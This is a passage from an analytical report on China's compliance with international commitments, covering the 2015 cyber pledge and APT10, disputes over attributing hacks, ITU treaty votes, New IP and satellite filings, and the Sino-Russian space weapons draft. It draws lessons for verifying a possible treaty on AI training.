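Stronger evidence came in December 2018, when the US Department of Justice charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two members of a hacking group known as APT10. Prosecutors said the men worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The alleged campaign ran from about 2006 to about 2018, continuing for some three years after the promise. Segal says the hackers targeted firms such as IBM that run computer systems for other companies.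 Thirteen more countries joined the accusation or expressed concern.

An indictment is only an accusation, and defendants who stay in China never have to answer it in court. But this one named people, an employer and a government office, which is far more detail than a security company's monthly totals provide. Segal concludes that Chinese commercial hacking had clearly returned by 2018, especially against aerospace, semiconductor and information technology companies.

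### Restraint, stealth or reorganisation

Some American officials credited their own pressure for the decline. MIT Technology Review reports that John Carlin, who had worked on the cases at the Justice Department, compared the indictments, sanctions and diplomacy to "a giant 'No trespassing' sign". FireEye's dates are compatible with this explanation, since the decline began around the time of the May 2014 indictment.

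But Xi was reorganising the Chinese military over the same period. He took charge of cyber policy in February 2014 and was cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Army hackers had been useful to state companies. The Australian think tank ASPI says the oil company CNOOC asked military intelligence in 2012 for information on American oil and gas firms. At the end of 2015 Xi moved the army's cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force, whose main job was to prepare for war.

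China may also simply have become better at hiding its hacking. CrowdStrike saw a "mission shift" from the army to the civilian security ministries, and ASPI's *Careful what you wish for* describes groups linked to the Ministry of State Security as more careful than their predecessors. On this view, as Segal puts it, Beijing "just intended to stop getting caught". Brookings, another US think tank, suggested that China might have moved resources from hacking to physical theft. China also had other ways to obtain technology, including recruiting scientists abroad, which ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) traces back to 1950.

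The reorganisation best explains the timing, and the APT10 case makes it hard to believe that the commercial hacking stopped completely. China probably did show some restraint, but it gave up little, because Xi already wanted the army's hackers to concentrate on military work. The restraint did not last, and Segal suggests that Chinese leaders may have seen little to gain from keeping the promise once Washington had imposed tariffs and blocked Chinese investments.

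Private monitoring can prove a minimum number of intrusions, and it can reveal large changes over time if the monitoring companies' customers and methods stay much the same. It cannot count undetected intrusions, and it seldom shows who ordered an intrusion or who used the stolen data. Because of these limits, outsiders could not say with confidence for about three years whether China was keeping its word. A treaty on AI training that relied only on outside monitoring could leave them in the same position.

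### Attribution in place of inspection

Verification in cyberspace depends on attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an attack. An investigator who finds malicious software in a company's network does not know whose it is, and so cannot say which state, if any, has broken a promise. An inspector who finds a missile in a silo does not have this problem. An AI treaty would have less of it, because a data centre has an address and an owner, though a state could still hide behind front companies or rent chips abroad.

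FireEye says its analysts trace an attack by comparing the intruders' tools and servers with those from earlier attacks. They also look at the language settings in the software, the hours the intruders work and the kind of victim they choose. An attacker can fake any of these clues, so analysts wait until many of them point to the same group. Even then, they have not necessarily identified a government behind it. FireEye thinks the Chinese groups range from military units and contractors to patriotic volunteers and criminals, and it questions whether the state directs them all to the same degree.

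Governments can fill some of the gaps with secret intelligence, but they don't like to publish it. According to Segal, the United States at first hesitated to accuse China publicly, partly for fear of exposing its own technical methods. The accuser often knows more than it is willing to show, and China can exploit that.

China has long demanded better evidence from those who accuse it of hacking. In 2013 a foreign ministry spokesman, Hong Lei, called accusations based on preliminary results "irresponsible and unprofessional". Another spokesman, Wang Wenbin, argued that online actors are difficult to trace and that findings should rest on evidence, not speculation, according to Global Times' *China is against cyberspace attacks, willing to cooperate with other countries*. When Japan accused Chinese hackers, a third spokesman, Guo Jiakun, objected that the Japanese had judged only by the aims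 and methods of the attack and that their technical evidence was inadequate, according to the Cuban newspaper Periódico 26.

The UN experts' 2015 report, which also contained the 11 norms, supports part of this position. Segal quotes its statement that accusations against states "should be substantiated", and its warning that the territory an attack comes from may not prove who is responsible. China and Russia had used the talks to object to American public accusations.

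The demand is fair in principle, but these statements do not specify how much evidence would be enough. Foreign investigators also cannot get some of the best evidence, such as records on servers inside China, unless the Chinese authorities cooperate. Xi said in 2015 that China would take seriously any information the Americans provided. But the promise obliged China only to cooperate in line with its own laws, so in some cases China could ask for proof that only it could supply.

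### Volt Typhoon, Salt Typhoon and China's own accusations

The two biggest recent disputes concern Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, names Microsoft gave to groups it links to the Chinese state. In February 2024, American agencies said Volt Typhoon had hidden in the networks of energy, water, transport and communications operators, in some cases for at least five years, so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. Later that year, officials said Salt Typhoon had broken into several large American telephone companies. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries linked that campaign to three Chinese technology companies.

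Even if China carried out both operations, neither clearly broke the 2015 promise, because the main accusations concern spying on communications and preparing for sabotage rather than commercial hacking. Volt Typhoon comes closer to breaking the UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure in peacetime, but hiding in a network is not yet damage.

The Chinese government denies both. China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center argued in 2024 that Volt Typhoon was a criminal gang and that American agencies had invented the link to China. DGAP, a German foreign-policy institute, cites this as an example of China using technical evidence to spread disinformation. DGAP also wants Western governments to consider accusing China only when they are certain it is responsible, which would make China's usual objections harder to sustain.

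There is one report of a partial admission. In April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had linked the attacks on American infrastructure to US support for Taiwan at a closed meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The remarks were indirect, but the Americans present took them as an admission. The Chinese government has not confirmed it.

China also accuses the United States of cyberattacks. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people as US National Security Agency employees and accused them of attacking the systems of the Asian Winter Games. That October the Ministry of State Security accused the agency of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time. Beijing Review (2025), a state magazine, urged China to publicise such cases with technical data and expert analysis, and to take them to the UN.

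China has a good argument that the US applies a double standard. The former American intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed widespread US hacking in 2013, and in 2018 the Pentagon adopted a strategy of disrupting attackers at their source. The US replies that spying for security differs from stealing for companies, but that distinction does not help a country whose networks the Americans have entered. Still, evidence of American hacking does not refute the evidence against Chinese groups, and to accept China's accusations, other countries would also have to trust an intelligence service that is a party to the dispute.

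### Who could judge

An international body could in theory decide such cases. In 2017 researchers at RAND proposed a group of independent experts with no government members, and Microsoft also called for an independent organisation. China does not seem to have responded clearly in public to either idea. Some cooperation exists outside government, such as *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a joint volume published through American and Chinese research institutes.

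AI may make the question of who decides who attacked more urgent. If attackers let AI models write their software, the code may show fewer of the personal habits that investigators use to recognise a group.

The United States would be reluctant to share its intelligence with an attribution body, and China would have to let outsiders judge its conduct. If investigators needed records from Chinese servers, China would have to accept something close to level 3. The body's voting rule would matter as much as its access to evidence. If the body decided by consensus, as China wants the UN cyber forum to do, an accused state with a seat could block any finding against itself.

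## The International Telecommunication Union: treaty votes, internet standards and satellite filings

ITU members write binding treaties and sometimes vote on them, whereas the UN cyber groups can only recommend rules, and a single member can block their reports. ITU members must also report their satellite plans to a common register, and a state that misses its deadlines can lose its claim. China has belonged to this system since 1972, so there is a long record of how it behaves under binding rules.

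### Treaties, standards and a register

The ITU has 194 member states. Every four years they hold a plenipotentiary conference, which elects the leadership, sets the budget and can amend the founding treaty. A separate conference, held roughly every four years, revises the Radio Regulations, the treaty on who may use which radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Another treaty, the International Telecommunication Regulations, covers telecom services that cross borders.

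Companies sit alongside governments in the ITU study groups that write technical standards. These standards, called Recommendations, are not binding until a government puts them into its own law. The ITU also keeps the Master International Frequency Register, which lists the frequencies that radio stations and satellites use. A properly recorded entry entitles its owner to protection from interference by later users.

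ITU delegates usually look for consensus, but each state has one vote and a majority can pass a text, so neither China nor the United States has a veto. A government that loses a vote can still attach reservations or refuse to sign.

### Dubai, December 2012

Governments met in Dubai for two weeks in December 2012 to update the International Telecommunication Regulations. They had last revised the treaty in 1988, when state monopolies still handled most international calls. The main dispute was whether a telecom treaty should deal with the internet at all.

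China supported the most far-reaching plan. A draft that leaked during the first week listed Russia, China, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Algeria, Sudan and Egypt as sponsors, though Egypt said it had not agreed to sponsor it. The draft declared that each state had a sovereign right to regulate the internet within its borders, which is close to China's principle of cyber sovereignty. It would also have given governments equal rights to manage internet names and addresses. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* explains that ICANN, a non-profit based in California, coordinates key parts of that system. The sponsors withdrew the plan within days.

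Four milder provisions stayed in the final package:

- States would "endeavour" to keep international networks secure and robust.
- They would also try to limit unsolicited bulk messages, or spam.
- The preamble recognised a right of states to have access to international telecom services. African governments pushed for this, and sanctions were part of the reason.
- A non-binding resolution said all governments should have an equal role in governing the internet, and asked the ITU to take an active part in its development.

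The United States argued that rules on spam would invite governments to regulate content, and that the resolution put the internet under an organisation of states. Supporters pointed to an article in the regulations which said that they did not address content. On the evening of 13 December Iran called for a vote on the preamble, and the text on the right of access passed by 77 to 33, with eight abstentions. The American delegation then said it would not sign, and Britain, Canada and others also refused.

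The next day, 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign did so. China, Russia, Brazil and most African and Arab states signed, but the United States, Japan, India and nearly all of Europe did not. The new regulations took effect in 2015 among the states that accepted them, while the others kept the 1988 version.

The binding clauses were weak because a state that only had to "endeavour" could comply by doing very little. The states that refused to sign were mostly worried about precedent, and the withdrawn draft gave them some reason to be. Signing required almost nothing of China, since the treaty gave nobody a right to examine Chinese networks, and it supported the idea that governments should have more say over the internet. The Dubai vote is good evidence that China wants governments to write the rules, but it shows little about what China would accept in a treaty with real obligations.

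### New IP

China next tried to change the internet through the ITU with an engineering proposal. In September 2019 Huawei, the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Unicom, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) asked an ITU advisory group to plan work on "New IP", a replacement for the Internet Protocol. Huawei engineer Richard Li already chaired an ITU group on what networks would need by 2030.

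The Internet Protocol (IP) sets out how computers address and forward data, which they divide into small pieces called packets. Each packet carries the addresses of its sender and receiver, which are 32 bits long in the older version of IP and 128 bits in the newer one. Routers try to pass each packet along, but it may arrive late or not at all. Software at either end detects missing packets and has them resent.

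New IP would have let addresses vary in length, so a cheap sensor could use a short one and different kinds of network could connect more easily. A packet could also carry instructions, which the designers called a contract, such as an instruction to routers to deliver it within a few milliseconds. The network itself would do more to confirm where packets came from. The designers also described a way to shut off traffic from an attacking address close to its source.

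The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open association of engineers that maintains IP, told the ITU in 2020 that it saw no evidence that the existing protocols would fall short of these needs. Its members were already working on guaranteed delivery times. They also warned that a second, incompatible protocol would split the network or force operators to translate between the two. The switch to the 128-bit version of IP, which the IETF had published in the 1990s, was still incomplete.

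Western governments had two political objections. If routers could read who had sent each packet and how to treat it, a state or its telecom companies could more easily watch people and cut them off. Moving the work to the ITU would also give governments more influence over a protocol that volunteers and companies had developed elsewhere.

Huawei replied that New IP was a purely technical project, open to engineers everywhere, and was not designed with any system of control in mind. It said that remote surgery, driverless vehicles and holographic calls would need guarantees that today's internet does not provide. The shut-off function also had a defensible use, since it could stop the floods of junk traffic that attackers use to bring down websites.

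The censorship argument was probably the weakest of the objections. China already filters its internet effectively with existing protocols, so it did not need a new one to do so. The engineers had a better case because the sponsors had published goals and presentations but no complete specification that others could test.

In December 2020 the ITU study groups considering the proposals failed to agree on taking them up. Huawei has since promoted "IPv6+", a set of extensions to the newer version of IP. Some critics see this as New IP under another name, but the extensions work with the existing internet, so they avoid the most serious technical objection to New IP.

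### What a Chinese Secretary-General could do

New IP failed while a Chinese engineer, Zhao Houlin, was running the ITU. Zhao joined its staff in 1986, and he headed its standards bureau and then served as deputy chief before becoming Secretary-General in 2015. He ran unopposed for both his four-year terms and won 176 of 178 votes for the second.

Critics of Chinese influence have some evidence from Zhao's time in office. In 2017 the ITU signed a letter of intent to cooperate on China's Belt and Road overseas infrastructure programme. In 2019 Zhao publicly questioned American warnings about Huawei, saying he had seen no proof. After leaving office, he attended the 2026 plenipotentiary conference as adviser to the head of China's delegation, according to MIIT's *中国代表团在国际电联2026年全权代表大会期间举行招待会* (2026).

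But a Secretary-General runs the secretariat and cannot vote on a treaty or approve a standard. Zhao could publicize an idea, but he could not get New IP past the study groups. His near-unanimous elections also don't prove that China controlled the membership. His American successor, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, also ran unopposed for her second term in November 2026 and won 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*.

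China's influence in the ITU probably depends more on how many people it sends than on who is Secretary-General. China's industry ministry (MIIT) says that more than 150 Chinese organisations belong to the ITU and that nearly 1,000 Chinese experts take part in its meetings and activities each year. Chinese companies have proposed ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance, and persistent drafting of such standards can shape what developing countries buy.

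### Doha, November 2026

The plenipotentiary conference met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Of the 194 members, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. At a reception there, Xiong Jijun, a vice-minister at MIIT, repeated China's support for a central UN role and called for a fairer and more transparent ITU.

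The 2012 dispute over the telecom regulations continued. Some proposals sought to reopen negotiations on them, and others to stop reviewing them. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the way the internet is now run, opposed new negotiations and cited the split in Dubai. In *Rebuilding Trust* (2026), it had also warned that governments might use ITU resolutions to expand the agency's authority over internet standards and network design. The ITU's closing announcement did not explain how the conference settled these questions, and CircleID notes that only authorised users could open the provisional Final Acts.

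The United States proposed more radical changes to the ITU's AI resolution than China did. Members adopted the resolution, the ITU's first on AI, in 2022, combining texts from the United States, Canada and Europe. In CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, telecom consultant Anthony Rutkowski compares six proposals to amend it and describes the one from China, India and Viet Nam as modest. The United States wanted to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", delete references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. The ban would have affected existing work, since the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) lists "Standards and Policy" as one of the three pillars of its AI programme.

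Gibson (2026) reports in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that the conference agreed to promote secure and interoperable AI, support international AI standards and help developing countries build skills. These priorities do not mention AI governance or ethics, so the United States may have got part of what it wanted.

China has also supported ITU work on AI safety. An engineer from China Telecom was the lead contact for the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *New Res (AI)*, which proposed standards to make AI in telecoms safe and trustworthy. Colleagues from India, Malaysia and Iran assisted. Any such standards the ITU adopted would be voluntary and would cover only AI in telecoms.

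China's clearest success in Doha was a resolution on the ITU's role in supporting lunar exploration, proposed with Russia and Brazil. The conference adopted it on 26 November. MIIT's *中俄巴联合推动国际电信联盟月球探索新决议在2026年全权代表大会顺利通过* (2026) calls it the first new resolution on radio that China has led at this level. Ten countries, including China, have already filed plans for lunar satellite networks. The resolution provides for more study and cooperation on lunar frequencies, and the ministry expects it to create predictable conditions for China's crewed landing and research station.

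### How a satellite claim works

The ITU's satellite rules require more of states than its resolutions do. A company cannot file for itself, so its government sends the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau the planned orbits, frequencies and number of satellites, ideally between two and seven years before the system starts operating. The Bureau publishes the plan so that other governments can object if they expect interference. For many frequencies, the filing government must then coordinate with governments that filed earlier, so filing early is an advantage.

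A government that files for satellite frequencies must bring them into use within seven years. For a large constellation in low orbit, this means keeping at least one suitable satellite in one of the planned orbits for 90 days. Until 2019, one satellite could secure a claim for thousands. A radio conference that year added deadlines for deploying the rest of the constellation in the main bands for satellite broadband.

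China tested these rules in the last week of December 2025, when it filed for more than 200,000 satellites. Two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, account for 96,714 each, and a newly registered research institute is responsible for both, according to CGTN (2026). Rwanda filed for more satellites in 2021, over 300,000, although CGTN calls the Chinese filings the largest constellation filings on record. ISS Tracker's *China files ITU paperwork for megaconstellations totaling nearly 200,000 satellites* says that each Chinese constellation would use 3,660 orbital planes and that CTC-1 had already reached the coordination stage.

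If CTC-1 uses the bands that the 2019 deadlines cover, China would have to meet this schedule:

| Deadline | Satellites required | If China falls short |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2032 | 1 | The claim lapses |
| End of 2034 | About 9,670 | The claim shrinks to ten times the number in orbit |
| End of 2037 | 48,357 | It shrinks to twice the number in orbit |
| End of 2039 | 96,714 | It shrinks to the number in orbit |

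For example, if China had 500 satellites in orbit at the end of 2034, it could keep a claim to 5,000. To keep this one constellation on schedule over the following three years, it would have to add about 35 satellites a day. Advanced Television's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (2026) reports that between 1,300 and 1,900 Chinese-made satellites are now in orbit. China is therefore very unlikely to build everything it has filed for. Grey (2026), in *The 200,000-Satellite Filing*, reads the filings as strategy rather than a deployment plan.

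China could hold its place in the queue for all 96,714 satellites until the end of 2034 with only one in orbit, and operators that file later may have to coordinate with a system that hardly exists. The ITU calls satellites that exist only in filings "paper satellites". The deadlines eventually remove them, but they can complicate other countries' plans for nine years first.

Chinese commentary presents the filings as routine. An article in Alta Grove's *China with recent ITU filings for 200000 satellites calls for greater transparency*, which cites China's national radio regulator, calls them "neither abrupt nor exceptional". Cheng and Ma (2026), in *Satellite industry set for rapid expansion*, acknowledge that a filing gives no final rights until the network has passed technical review and the operator has launched on time. This defence is legally sound. The United States made a similar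 filing in 2019 for 30,000 more satellites on behalf of SpaceX, which runs the Starlink internet service.

China was accusing SpaceX of crowding shared orbits at about the same time, and it has practical reasons to complain. SpaceX already has far more satellites in low orbit than any Chinese operator, and in January 2026 American regulators approved another 7,500, as IEEE ComSoc's *China ITU filing to put ~200K satellites in low earth orbit* reports. In 2021 China also told the UN Secretary-General that its space station had twice moved to avoid a Starlink satellite. The United States replied that neither encounter had been close enough to require an emergency warning. The ITU could not have settled that dispute, because its rules cover radio interference, not collisions.

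China has complained about crowding in orbit while filing for 200,000 satellites of its own. The two are hard to reconcile, but the ITU rewards early claims, so a country that believes its rival is taking the best orbits has a strong reason to file early and for large numbers of satellites.

### What the ITU can ask, and why it has no inspectors

The Bureau checks each filing against the Radio Regulations and asks for corrections if something is missing. Later it can require the names of the satellite's manufacturer and launch provider, and the dates of the contracts. At each deployment deadline, the government has to report how many satellites it has in orbit and which rockets launched them.

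When a government says it has brought a satellite into use, a rival that thinks the satellite cannot transmit on those frequencies can tell the Bureau. If the Bureau finds the information reliable, it asks the first government for an explanation and evidence. A government that doesn't answer, or cannot support its claim, can lose its entry in the register. Disputed cases go to the Radio Regulations Board, a panel of 12 part-time experts who are supposed to act independently of their governments. One of them, Cheng Jianjun of China, won a new term in Doha and is due to chair the board in 2027, according to the state news agency Xinhua.

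States can check satellites against their filings without a visit, because telescopes and radar can count satellites from the ground and radio stations in other countries can measure what the satellites transmit. The ITU has no monitoring network of its own and relies on stations that states make available. Its founders wanted to connect national networks, not to limit weapons. Its main penalty is to withdraw protection from interference, so a state that wants that protection has a reason to report honestly.

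This incentive does not work against a state that is willing to ignore the ITU. In 2023 Iran complained that Starlink terminals were operating on its territory without a licence. The board sided with Iran and repeatedly asked the United States to stop the service there, along with Norway, which had filed some of Starlink's frequencies. People in Iran kept using the terminals. The board could criticise the two governments, but it could not make SpaceX switch off the service.

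The issue will return at the next world radio conference, which China is hosting in Shanghai in October 2027. The agenda includes measures against unlicensed satellite terminals. China's interests on this subject are close to Iran's, because foreign satellite internet could bypass Chinese censorship. Delegates will also consider frequencies for the Moon and for satellites that connect directly to ordinary phones. As host, China will gain prestige and some influence over the proceedings, but it will have one vote, like every other member state.

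The ITU's constitution largely exempts military radio. All member states "retain their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations", although they should avoid harmful interference as far as possible. Governments have thus exempted the equipment they would least want foreigners to examine.

### Whether China keeps the rules

China's record on satellite filings looks good. It filed for frequencies for its BeiDou navigation system in April 2000, which gave it until April 2007 to start using them. It launched a satellite on 14 April 2007 and received the first signal three days later, just before the deadline. Some of the frequencies overlapped with those planned for Europe's Galileo system, and the two sides negotiated for years before settling the matter through ITU coordination in 2015.

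The next test will be Guowang, a state-backed broadband constellation that China filed for in 2020. Of its 12,992 planned satellites, about 1,300 are due in orbit by late 2029 and half by late 2032. If China falls behind, it could accept a smaller claim or ask for more time. Other states have asked the ITU for extensions, so a request alone would not show bad faith.

There is more doubt about interference. In 2013 the BBC said somebody was jamming its English-language shortwave broadcasts in Asia. It thought the scale pointed to "a well-resourced country such as China", but could not identify the source for certain. Deliberate jamming would break the Radio Regulations. As with hacking, outsiders could detect the jamming more easily than prove who was responsible.

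ITU checks combine levels 1 and 2 on the five-level scale. The reporting is stricter than level 1 normally implies, because it is compulsory and a state that fails to report can lose rights. China has accepted this for decades, which counts against the view that it rejects all outside scrutiny. But the ITU never asks to enter a Chinese satellite factory or control centre, and a satellite in orbit is visible to everyone. A register of AI data centres could set similar deadlines and withdraw a benefit from states that fail to report, but it would need another way to find out what the chips inside were doing.

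## The space weapons treaty China drafted, and the space rules it declined

China's codes of conduct for cyberspace were voluntary, and the ITU's rules existed long before China joined. On weapons in outer space, China and Russia wrote a complete draft treaty, so they could decide how much verification to include. Diplomats call it the PPWT, after its main aim of preventing the placement of weapons in space. They submitted the draft to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2008 and revised it in June 2014. The conference has never begun negotiating it.

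In June 2002 China, Russia and five other countries outlined a treaty to forbid conventional weapons in orbit. They wanted to close a gap in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit but does not mention conventional ones. Su (2015), in *Space Arms Control*, calls this the largest loophole in the 1967 treaty's article on weapons. Under that article, a satellite that carried a laser or a small interceptor to destroy other satellites would be legal.

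China's disarmament ambassador, Hu Xiaodi, promoted the outline at the UN two years later. In *The First Committee of the 59th General Assembly Thematic Discussion*, Hu (2004) named two gaps in existing law: states could station conventional weapons in space, and they could use force "from the Earth's surface against outer space objects". The draft treaty dealt with the first gap much more thoroughly than the second.

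### What the two drafts would ban

The 2014 version of Russia and China's *Draft Treaty on the Prevention of the Placement of Weapons* would bar its parties from placing any weapons in outer space and from using or threatening force against each other's satellites. It would also bar them from helping anyone else do either.

Under the draft treaty, an object counts as "placed" in space once it has circled the Earth, followed part of an orbit before leaving it, or taken up a permanent position in space. A missile launched from the ground straight at its target does none of these things. States could therefore keep building, testing and deploying ground-based anti-satellite missiles, as long as they did not fire them at another party's satellite.

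The 2014 text defines a weapon as any object or component "produced or converted" to damage or disrupt things in space, in the air or on the ground, or to harm people. Whether something is a weapon therefore depends on its makers' intent. In January 2022, the Chinese satellite Shijian-21 took hold of a dead navigation satellite and towed it out of the way. A craft that can do this could also drag away a working satellite, but under the definition it is not a weapon if China built it to clear debris. An inspector could examine every part and still not know why it was built. An AI treaty that defined forbidden systems by their developers' intentions would have the same problem, which is a good reason to count chips and computing power instead.

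The Acronym Institute's *Draft Text on the Placement of Weapons in Outer Space* (2008) reproduces the earlier version, which differed in several ways:

| Subject | 2008 draft | 2014 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Where space begins | About 100 km above sea level | No set altitude |
| Forbidden force | Any hostile action, including temporary disruption or a forced change of orbit | Action intended to damage another state's satellite |
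| Protected satellites | All | Those of the treaty's parties |
| Response to a breach | An executive organisation takes steps to end it | A meeting of the parties may declare a violation, and the organisation may take the case to the UN |
| Amendments | By majority | By consensus |
| Verification | A possible later protocol | The parties recognise the need for it, but a protocol is still only a possibility |
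| Entry into force | 20 ratifications, including all five permanent members of the Security Council | The same |

Some of these changes met American complaints about the first draft, but they also made the treaty weaker. Under the 2014 wording, a state could probably jam a satellite for an hour, since temporary interference may not damage it. The switch to requiring consensus for amendments let any party veto later attempts to tighten the treaty.

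Under the treaty's rule on entry into force, none of the Security Council's five permanent members would be bound unless the other four had also ratified. This is a reasonable condition for a treaty about great-power rivalry. It also means China took little risk in proposing the treaty, because the United States was very unlikely to ratify it.

### Why the sponsors left verification for later

The preambles of both drafts recall UN resolutions that ask for "effective and verifiable" agreements, but the articles contain no verification system. They say that measures to verify compliance "may" be the subject of an additional protocol, but set no deadline, list no methods and create no duty to negotiate. A party would not have to join the protocol if other states wrote one. Until a protocol existed, parties could take agreed steps to build confidence, which would be voluntary unless they decided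 otherwise.

The 2014 version does let a state that suspects a violation ask the other state for an explanation, and then for consultations. If still unsatisfied, it could take its evidence to the executive organisation, which could call a meeting of the parties to decide whether there had been a violation. The organisation could also refer the case to the General Assembly or to the Security Council, where China and Russia have vetoes.

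The accusing state would have to find the evidence itself. The organisation could develop procedures for sharing and analysing data, but the draft does not let it send anyone to a launch site or a satellite factory. Another protocol would set the organisation's voting rules and working methods.

China and Russia explained their approach in an informal paper, "Verification Aspects of PAROS" (PAROS is the UN's abbreviation for the prevention of an arms race in outer space). Hu presented it in August 2004, according to Reaching Critical Will (2004), a group that follows the Geneva talks. *China Calls For Preventing Outer Space Arms Race* (2005) reports that the informal papers concluded that cost and technology would make verification very difficult. On 22 May 2006, the two countries submitted a working paper also titled "Verification Aspects of PAROS" (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents 2006*,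 2006), which suggested setting verification aside until conditions were ripe and negotiating a treaty without it.

Duan Zhanyuan, a Chinese defence ministry official, gave a fuller explanation at a Geneva conference in March 2005, where he presented his personal views. His paper appears in UNIDIR's *Safeguarding Space Security* (2006). Duan compared two ways to check a ban. He thought sensors that watch satellites in orbit would have a very limited ability to tell a permitted satellite from a weapon, because so many satellites have both civilian and military uses. Inspectors at launch sites would do better and be relatively cheap, he argued, because every weapon bound for orbit has to leave from Earth. He thought it a good idea to station permanent observers at each site, but he also called this "highly intrusive" and wrote that the key point was whether countries with space programmes would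 accept it.

The method Duan thought most effective was also inexpensive, so on his account the main obstacle was secrecy rather than cost or technology. He did not say whether China would accept observers at its own launch sites. Su, who is also Chinese, considers on-site inspections unrealistic because space activities are so confidential and sensitive.

Duan cited the Outer Space Treaty as a precedent for a treaty without verification, pointing out that its lack of a verification system had caused no serious concern in almost 40 years. That was a fair point in 2005, but it may only show that no government much wanted to put nuclear weapons in orbit. By 2024, the United States was accusing Russia of wanting to do so.

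The order of work that China and Russia proposed was almost the opposite of the one UN members had already agreed on. In 1988 the UN Disarmament Commission, to which all UN members belong, unanimously adopted 16 principles of verification, which UNIDIR's *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024) lists. Under the ninth, states should address verification "at the outset and at every stage of negotiations".

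This alone does not show that China was insincere. Nancy Gallagher, an American arms control scholar who spoke at the same conference as Duan, warned against judging a state's sincerity by whether it would agree on verification in advance. She thought states should identify information they could exchange immediately, such as complete and timely entries in the UN's register of space objects, because all satellite operators want to avoid collisions.

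### The American objections and the sponsors' replies

The United States answered the first draft in August 2008. The US Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament's *Analysis of a Draft Treaty on Prevention of the Placement of Weapons* (2008) contains three main criticisms that bear on compliance:

- The draft had no legally binding system for checking whether parties kept it.
- It left ground-based anti-satellite weapons alone, although these could do the same job as the weapons it banned.
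- A state could develop, build and store orbital weapons on the ground, and test them on flights that did not reach orbit. It could then leave the treaty at six months' notice and launch them.

The third problem, which arms controllers call breakout, is perhaps the most serious. Even perfect inspections at launch sites would not solve it, because stored weapons would be legal until somebody put them on a rocket.

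The American delegation also objected to amendments by majority vote, and it called the executive organisation's open-ended power to end violations "unacceptable". A US government that wanted strong enforcement would instead have asked for that power to be better defined.

In the same paper, the delegation wrote that for nearly three decades the United States had considered an effectively verifiable ban on space-based weapons or ground-based anti-satellite systems impossible to write. It was therefore criticising the draft for lacking effective verification, which it believed nobody could provide. It added that further arms control limits on space systems were not in American interests and that it would not support a committee to negotiate the treaty. China could reasonably conclude that adding a verification annex would not have changed the American position.

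In a written reply in August 2009, the sponsors said that the draft would forbid any party to use a ground-based weapon against another party's satellite, and that a ban on possessing such weapons would be very hard to verify. According to the American analysis, Russian officials had already said in informal talks in February 2007 that verifying such a ban was unrealistic. A technical reason for this view is that an interceptor that can hit a missile warhead above the atmosphere can usually hit a satellite in low orbit too, so a ban on anti-satellite weapons would have to deal with missile defences, which neither the United States nor Russia would give up.

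US officials still objected to the draft treaty after its 2014 revision. Frank Rose, a State Department official, told the conference in June 2014 that the draft still failed to cover ground-based systems, which he considered the greatest and most imminent threat to satellites. That September, SpaceNews reported, his colleague Robert Wood said the revised draft "remains fundamentally flawed", partly because it still had no verification mechanism. The debate became angrier after the United States announced plans for Space Force. Shephard Media's *US dismisses 'hypocritical' draft space weapons treaty* reports that the Russian and Chinese representatives said their intentions were good and urged the United States to work with them on a text everyone could accept. Neither side offered a verification proposal.

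### Could anyone have checked a ban?

Canada studied the question in the 1980s under the name PAXSAT. One of its two studies, PAXSAT A, examined whether one satellite could determine another's purpose. The inspecting craft would fly close to its target and examine it with cameras, heat sensors, radar and radio receivers. Analysts would compare the findings with the mission the owner had declared. A communications satellite, for example, needs large antennas and a steady power supply but has little use for a big mirror or a large stock of fuel. The study concluded that engineers could build such a craft largely with the technology of the time. Canada returned to the idea in a working paper of 15 June 2006, less than a month after China and Russia submitted theirs.

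Phillip Baines, a Canadian official who had worked on verification technology as an engineer, argued at the 2005 conference that technical difficulty and cost need not prevent a verified ban. He was partly right, since several states now fly satellites close to those of other countries. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI counts these approaches among the important military developments in space in 2025. But a craft that can approach a military satellite to inspect it can also approach to attack it, so inspection satellites would need careful rules of their own.

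Tracking from the ground has also improved. States and companies follow objects in orbit with radar, telescopes and radio receivers, and can predict where an object will be. According to UNIDIR's 2024 paper, very small satellites, large constellations and small debris are harder to follow, and states need ways to detect false data. Tracking a satellite's position and movement may reveal suspicious behaviour, but not necessarily what is inside the satellite.

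Experts disagree about how much of an obstacle verification is. Gleason (2024), in *Charting a Path*, considers it surmountable and says governments often blame it for political failures. Secure World Foundation's *Verifying Compliance Constructs to Constrain Counterspace Capabilities* (2024) finds clear technical hurdles and expects that any verifiable agreement will need both better sensors and political progress. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the difficulty of verification depends on what a treaty forbids. Outsiders can see at once when somebody blows up a satellite, but they would find it much harder to prove that nobody had hidden a weapon among thousands of ordinary satellites.

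That would probably require inspectors to visit launch sites. In 1988, the Soviet Union proposed an International Space Inspectorate with permanent teams at every launch site. UNIDIR's *Prevention of an Arms Race in Outer Space*, a guide to the Geneva talks, covers both this plan and PAXSAT. The Soviet plan amounted to level 3 on the five-level scale. Russia co-sponsored the PPWT, but it included no such inspections.

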